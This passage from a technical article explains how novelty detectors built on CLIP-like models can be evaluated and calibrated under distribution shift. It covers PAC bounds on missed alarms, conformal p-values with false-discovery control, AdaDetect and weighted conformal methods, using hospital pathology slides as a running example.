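Streetcars were absent from the source data in the CIFAR100 tests, but they are common in captioned images on the web. ZOC's success with them may therefore show that CLIP recognises streetcars, not that it can detect something unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues raised a similar doubt about Outlier Exposure.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, searched the model's training data for copies of images from 35 test datasets. It found none for nine of them, and the largest overlap was 21.5%. For CIFAR-100 the overlap was 5%, and according to *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) it improved CLIP's performance there. But a search for copies doesn't address the main objection, because CLIP could have trained on thousands of other images of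 streetcars without seeing any from the test.

Pretraining may have covered the shift as well as the novel class. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that a small part of CLIP's training data resembled the images in natural-shift tests, and concluded that this overlap helped CLIP on those tests. CLIP's robustness did not carry over to the benchmark's other test sets. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* found that the source of the training data affected novelty detection more than the amount did.

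For a user who only needs the system to flag the right images, it is an advantage if the pretrained model has already seen a class that is new to the classifier. For example, a hospital's classifier might cover five tumour types, and a patient might have a well-documented sixth that appeared in the pretraining data. The same advantage applies to any class that is missing from the classifier's list but common in the pretraining data, and many new classes in practice are of this kind.

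It fails for a disease that nobody had described when the pretraining data were collected, or for images from a new kind of instrument. No caption contains the disease's name, so ZOC and TLSA cannot propose it, and the images may cluster around the most similar known disease, as the keyboards did around "computer". A new instrument could also make familiar diseases look unlike anything in the pretraining data. High scores on streetcars and landscapes are weak evidence of performance in either case, so a hospital could easily overestimate its ability to detect a new disease.

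*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite pictures, because everyday objects overlap with the pretraining classes. Specialised images reduce this overlap, but public slide collections and descriptions of known tumours can still end up in pretraining data. A stricter test would use a disease first described after the model's training data were collected. A zero-shot detector would have to rely on the disease's resemblance to older ones, while an adaptive method could still learn from unlabelled images of it from the target hospital.

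## Can a deployed detector keep its promised rates of false and missed alarms?

A novelty score only ranks slides, so a hospital has to pick a threshold to act on it. The hospital will want to know how many known tumours that threshold will flag and how many new ones it will miss. AUROC does not give either number, because it is calculated without choosing a threshold.

In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of slides from known classes before the shift and 26% after it. The second hospital could get back to 5% by raising the threshold to 2.645, but the detector would then catch 64% of new tumours instead of 91%. The hospital cannot work out the new threshold or the loss in detection from the source data alone. Unlabelled target data can help, but any method that uses them to guarantee an error rate needs some assumption about the known classes.

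### Estimating missed alarms by subtraction

Engineers usually choose a threshold by its false-alarm rate because they have plenty of known inputs to test it on. They can't measure the missed-alarm rate in the same way because they have no labelled novel inputs. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to bound that rate anyway. Its example is a survey of freshwater insects, where the samples contain species absent from the classifier's training data and a scientist examines each alarm.

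The method uses the same subtraction as PU learning. If F(t) is the fraction of inputs that score at or below a threshold t, and the known classes have not shifted, the missed-alarm rate is

F_novel(t) = (F_target(t) − (1 − α) · F_known(t)) / α

In the unshifted example with α = 0.05, the threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of source slides and 90.7% of target slides. The formula gives a missed-alarm rate of (0.907 − 0.95 × 0.95) / 0.05, or about 9%, which is correct. The algorithm repeats this calculation at every observed score and returns the highest threshold with an estimated missed-alarm rate of at most q. For q = 0.05, that threshold is about 1.36, which flags 8.8% of the known slides.

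The guarantee is of the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold catches at least a fraction 1 − q − ε of novel inputs, provided that the source and target samples each contain more than

n = ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs. The table gives this number for q, ε and δ all equal to 0.05, which promises 90% detection with 95% confidence.

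| Novel-class share α | Inputs needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7,900 |
| 0.20 | 71,000 |
| 0.10 | 315,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 million |
| 0.01 | 35 million |

The required sample size grows roughly as 1/α² because the formula divides any sampling error by α. A hospital that prepares 1,000 slides a week would need about 25 years to collect the 1.3 million.

However, the method can do better in practice than the theory guarantees. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) tested it on eight datasets, hiding some classes in each. With q = 0.05, detection was very close to 95% on the four largest datasets, where each sample had about 5,000 to 10,000 inputs and α was at least 0.1. In simulations, detection often fell short of the target when both the sample and α were small.

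Guaranteeing a limit on the rate of missed alarms does not limit the rate of false alarms. A weak detector can always catch 95% of novel inputs by flagging most of the known ones too. On six of the datasets, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the data and on α. It was generally higher on the two image collections.

The method also needs α or an upper limit on it. Liu and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge or inspecting a sample of the target data. A pathologist who finds no new tumour in 59 random slides can be 95% confident that α is below 5%. A limit above the true value keeps the guarantee for any detector that tends to score target inputs at least as high as source inputs, but it can cause many more false alarms. If the hospital assumed α = 0.06 when the truth was 0.05, a sixth of the mixture treated as novel would be known slides. To catch 95% of that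 mixture in the example, the hospital would have to lower the threshold until the detector flagged 70% of all known slides.

The effect was milder on real datasets. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by at most 0.01, the detection rate rose by no more than 4.7 percentage points, while the false-alarm rate rose by up to 24.6. They also estimated α from the data. Several estimators worked well with enough data, but none provides a guaranteed upper limit on α.

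### What a shift does to the subtraction

Now let the known scores move up by one standard deviation, as in the earlier example. The threshold of 1.645 flags 29.2% of the target. Subtracting the source's false-alarm rate of 5% gives an estimated detection rate of

(0.292 − 0.95 × 0.05) / 0.05 = 4.89

or 489%. A detection rate above 100% is impossible, and sampling error can't explain an excess this large. With 1,000 target slides, the standard error of the estimate is about 29 percentage points. The known slides must have changed, or α must be far larger than 0.05.

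Clipping the estimated curve to lie between 0 and 1 would hide this warning by turning the impossible 489% into 100%. Liu and colleagues describe clipping because noise alone can push the curve outside that range, but when they tried it, it didn't improve the results. Estimating α from the same data would also hide the problem. In the example, the theory for unshifted known classes gives a lower bound on α of at least 25%, and with α that large the impossible value disappears.

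A smaller shift may give no warning at all. If F_S and F_T are the false-alarm rates on source slides and on known target slides, then

estimated detection = true detection + ((1 − α)/α) · (F_T − F_S)

With α = 0.05, each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds 19 points to the estimated detection rate. If a detector really catches 60% of new tumours, and a mild change of stain raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%, the estimated detection rate is 98%.

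The algorithm can also fail under the larger shift without giving an impossible estimate at the threshold it returns. It returns the highest threshold with an estimated detection rate of 95%, which is about 2.97 in the shifted example. At that threshold the detector catches only 51% of new tumours. The shifted known slides have high scores, so the formula counts them as detected novelties and the threshold ends up too high. A shift that would cause false alarms at a fixed threshold therefore causes missed alarms here. If the shift instead made known slides look more familiar, the estimate would be too low and the algorithm would set the threshold lower than necessary.

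### Controlling the share of false flags

Conformal novelty detection makes a different promise, about the fraction of flags that are false. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard version. The engineers set aside n known inputs that played no part in training the detector. They then give each new input a p-value:

p = (1 + number of reference inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

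If 9 of 999 reference slides score at least as high as a new slide, the new slide's p-value is 0.01. When known target slides come from the same distribution as the reference slides, each has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. This holds for any scoring model.

That still allows about 48 false alarms among 950 known slides. To limit the share of flags that are false, engineers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the whole batch. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k · q/m, and flags those k inputs. The average share of false flags, called the false discovery rate, is then at most q. In a batch with no novel inputs every flag is false, so at most a fraction q of such batches should produce any flags.

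In the unshifted Gaussian example with q = 0.10 and a large reference set, the procedure flags about 34 of 1,000 slides, of which 3 show known tumours. It catches 62% of the new tumours, compared with 91% at the threshold of 1.645, because keeping false flags rare requires a stricter cut-off. After the shift, it flags about 160 slides, of which 120 show known tumours, so 75% of the flags are false, although the procedure is supposed to keep that share to 10%.

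The promised rate is an average over many possible reference sets, even when its assumption holds, and a hospital has only one. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 and 1,000 reference inputs. For 31% of the reference sets, the average share of false flags was above the 10% target. A stricter correction reduced this to at most 2% of reference sets, but at one setting it also cut the fraction of novelties found from 56% to 0.1%. With 5,000 reference inputs, the same setting lowered that fraction only from 61% to 48%.

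### Learning the score from the target batch

The standard version fixes its score before it receives any target data. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, let the score learn from the unlabelled batch. Their method, AdaDetect, is a domain discriminator with a safeguard:

1. Split the known inputs into a training part and a reference part.
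2. Mix the reference part into the target batch, without marking which inputs are which.
3. Train a classifier to separate the training part from this mixture, and use its output as the novelty score.
4. Compute p-values for the target inputs by comparing their scores with those of the reference part.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

A classifier that memorises its training data would normally score the batch too high. Here the reference and target inputs carry the same label in training, so the classifier memorises both and the comparison between them stays fair. The limit on false flags therefore holds even if the classifier is poor.

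In one test, the known class was the handwritten digit 4 and the novel class was 9. The test used 5,000 known images and a batch of 1,000 images, 10% of them novel, with a target of 10% false flags. AdaDetect with a convolutional network found 93% of the novel digits, and 9% of its flags were false on average. A similar network trained only on known digits found 3%. On a mammography dataset, AdaDetect with a random forest found 48% of the novelties, compared with 5% for an isolation forest trained only on known examples. AdaDetect's performance still depended heavily on the classifier, and with a random forest it found only 3% of the novel digits.

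AdaDetect requires known target inputs to be exchangeable with the reference inputs, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint distribution of the data. Shift breaks this condition, and AdaDetect, like any domain discriminator, may then learn the shift instead of the new class. If it learned to recognise the second hospital's scanner, every target slide could score higher than every reference slide. All 1,000 target slides would then get the smallest possible p-value, and AdaDetect would flag the whole batch, 95% of which would be known tumours.

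### Reweighting for covariate shift

If engineers know how the known inputs have shifted, they can correct the p-values. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give each input a weight w(x), which says how much more common such inputs are among known target inputs than among source inputs. The sums of weights replace the counts:

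p = (w(x) + total weight of reference inputs scoring at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all reference inputs)

In the three-group example, group B grows from 10% of source slides to 50% of known target slides, so its slides get a weight of 5. Slides in A get 0.57, and slides in N get 0. If the score ranks N highest, followed by B and then A, a slide in B has a p-value of at most about 0.12 before reweighting and up to 0.50 afterwards, so B no longer looks unusual. Slides in N still have p-values near zero.

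Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw². By this measure, 1,000 source slides with these weights are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't help with slides unlike any in the source, because there are no similar source slides to give more weight to.

Weighted p-values can depend on one another in ways that the usual proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure doesn't cover. Jin and Candès therefore developed weighted conformalized selection, which sets a separate cut-off for each input and keeps the false discovery rate below its target when the weights are correct. In their simulations, with 1,000 reference inputs and 10% to 50% outliers, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also kept the rate below the target and found about as many outliers.

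Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proved that the false discovery rate can exceed its target, which had been an open question for three years. In the counterexample, 80 reference inputs and 8 test inputs give a rate of 11.4% for a target of 10%. The largest excess in Lim's searches was 51% of the target, and it required extreme weights. Lim also gives a lower target that restores the guarantee.

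Wrong weights endanger a hospital much more than this excess does. Hennhöfer and Preisach cite a guaranteed limit that rises from 10% to about 40% when the estimated weights are off by up to a factor of two. Jin and Candès tested outlier detection with known weights, for example on bank records they had resampled by age, marital status, education and housing.

Engineers who don't know the weights usually estimate them by comparing source inputs with unlabelled target inputs. This can fail in novelty detection because the target batch includes the new class. In the unshifted three-group example, it would give group N a weight of 3.45, the ratio of its target share to its source share. The reweighted reference set would then match the whole target batch, so the new tumours would no longer stand out. The weights have to come from known cases, or from recorded variables such as age and referring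 clinic if these account for the shift among the known tumours.

### How many inputs, and how long a wait

With n reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which limits detection however good the score is. Hennhöfer and Preisach consider a batch of 1,000 with 1,000 reference inputs and a target of 10% false flags. A perfect score finds all the novel inputs if there are ten. If there are five, it finds only 3% of them on average, because five p-values of 1/1,001 aren't small enough to pass the procedure by themselves.

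Avoiding this limit requires roughly 1/(qα) reference inputs. With q = 0.10, that is 200 for α = 0.05, 1,000 for α = 0.01 and 10,000 for α = 0.001. These are labelled known inputs, which the first hospital may well have.

Even with 1,000 reference inputs, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 found only 43% of the novelties when they made up 2% of the batch and 10% when they made up 1%. AUROC is a poor guide to how many novelties a detector will find because the procedure uses only the extreme end of the ranking. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two scores that both had an AUROC of 0.9, on data with 5% novelties. The score that gave some novelties extremely small p-values and others ordinary ones found 49.5% of them. The other score, which made most novelties look moderately unusual, found 0.02%.

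The chance of finding a novel input also depends on batch size. With a single novel input and 2,500 reference inputs, the chance was 75% in a batch of 25 and 45% in a batch of 250, although the input's p-value was the same in both. Adding nine more novel inputs to the larger batch raised the chance to 70%. Waiting to collect a larger batch therefore helps if new tumours keep arriving, but a lone case becomes harder to find as known slides accumulate. Small batches create more chances for false alarms because the procedure runs more often. Even if no new tumour ever appears, a hospital that runs it every week with a 10% target could get about five batches a year with false flags.

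Sequential tests don't need fixed batches. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by c · p^(c − 1) for each new p-value, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Small p-values raise the product and large ones lower it. If the p-values are valid at every step, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 without a real change is at most 1%. Using a fixed reference set doesn't guarantee that validity.

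The delay depends heavily on c. Suppose 5% of slides show a new tumour and each of these has a p-value of 0.001. With c = 0.9, the total reaches 100 after about 190 slides at the average growth rate, nine or ten of which show the new tumour. With c = 0.5, the known slides lower the total faster than the new ones raise it, so the alarm may never come. The alarm doesn't identify which slides are new, and a change of stain can also trigger it.

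### Checking the rates by hiding a class and labelling a sample

The hidden-class test that Chaudhari and colleagues suggest for tuning can also simulate the arrival of a new tumour type. The hospital retrains the detector without one known type and measures how many slides of that type it catches, which tests the whole procedure, including the threshold. If the detector catches all of 59 hidden slides, the hospital can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of slides of that type.

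The result applies only to the type that was hidden. False-alarm rates in Liu and colleagues' tests varied widely between datasets, so it makes sense to hide each known type in turn and look at the worst result as well as the average. The hidden type should also make up a realistic share of the batch. A test on the first hospital's slides leaves out the domain shift, so the second hospital should use its own slides if it has diagnoses for some of them. Its engineers can withhold one familiar type from training, leave it unlabelled in the target batch, and use the diagnoses only to score the result.

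Labelling a few flagged slides is the easiest way to check the rate of false alarms, and it requires no assumption about shift. In the Gaussian example, a pathologist who examined 30 randomly chosen flagged slides would find about 15 new tumours without the shift and about 5 with it.

Flagged slides can reveal the problem, but they all have high scores, so the hospital needs a random sample of target slides to set a new threshold. If a sample of 200 includes 190 slides with tumours of known classes, the engineers can set the threshold to flag 5% of those 190. The true false-alarm rate will then usually be between about 2% and 8%, far below the 26% that would otherwise go unnoticed.

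Missed alarms take more work to check because the missed tumours are scattered among the many unflagged slides. In the shifted example, the subtraction method was supposed to detect 95% of new tumours but detected only 51%, and about 2.6% of the unflagged slides showed new tumours. A pathologist who examined 100 unflagged slides at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one missed tumour. If the detector caught 95%, as it does without the shift, the chance would be about 25%. Finding one missed tumour in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that the detection rate is below 95%, but finding two or three is a good reason to label more slides.
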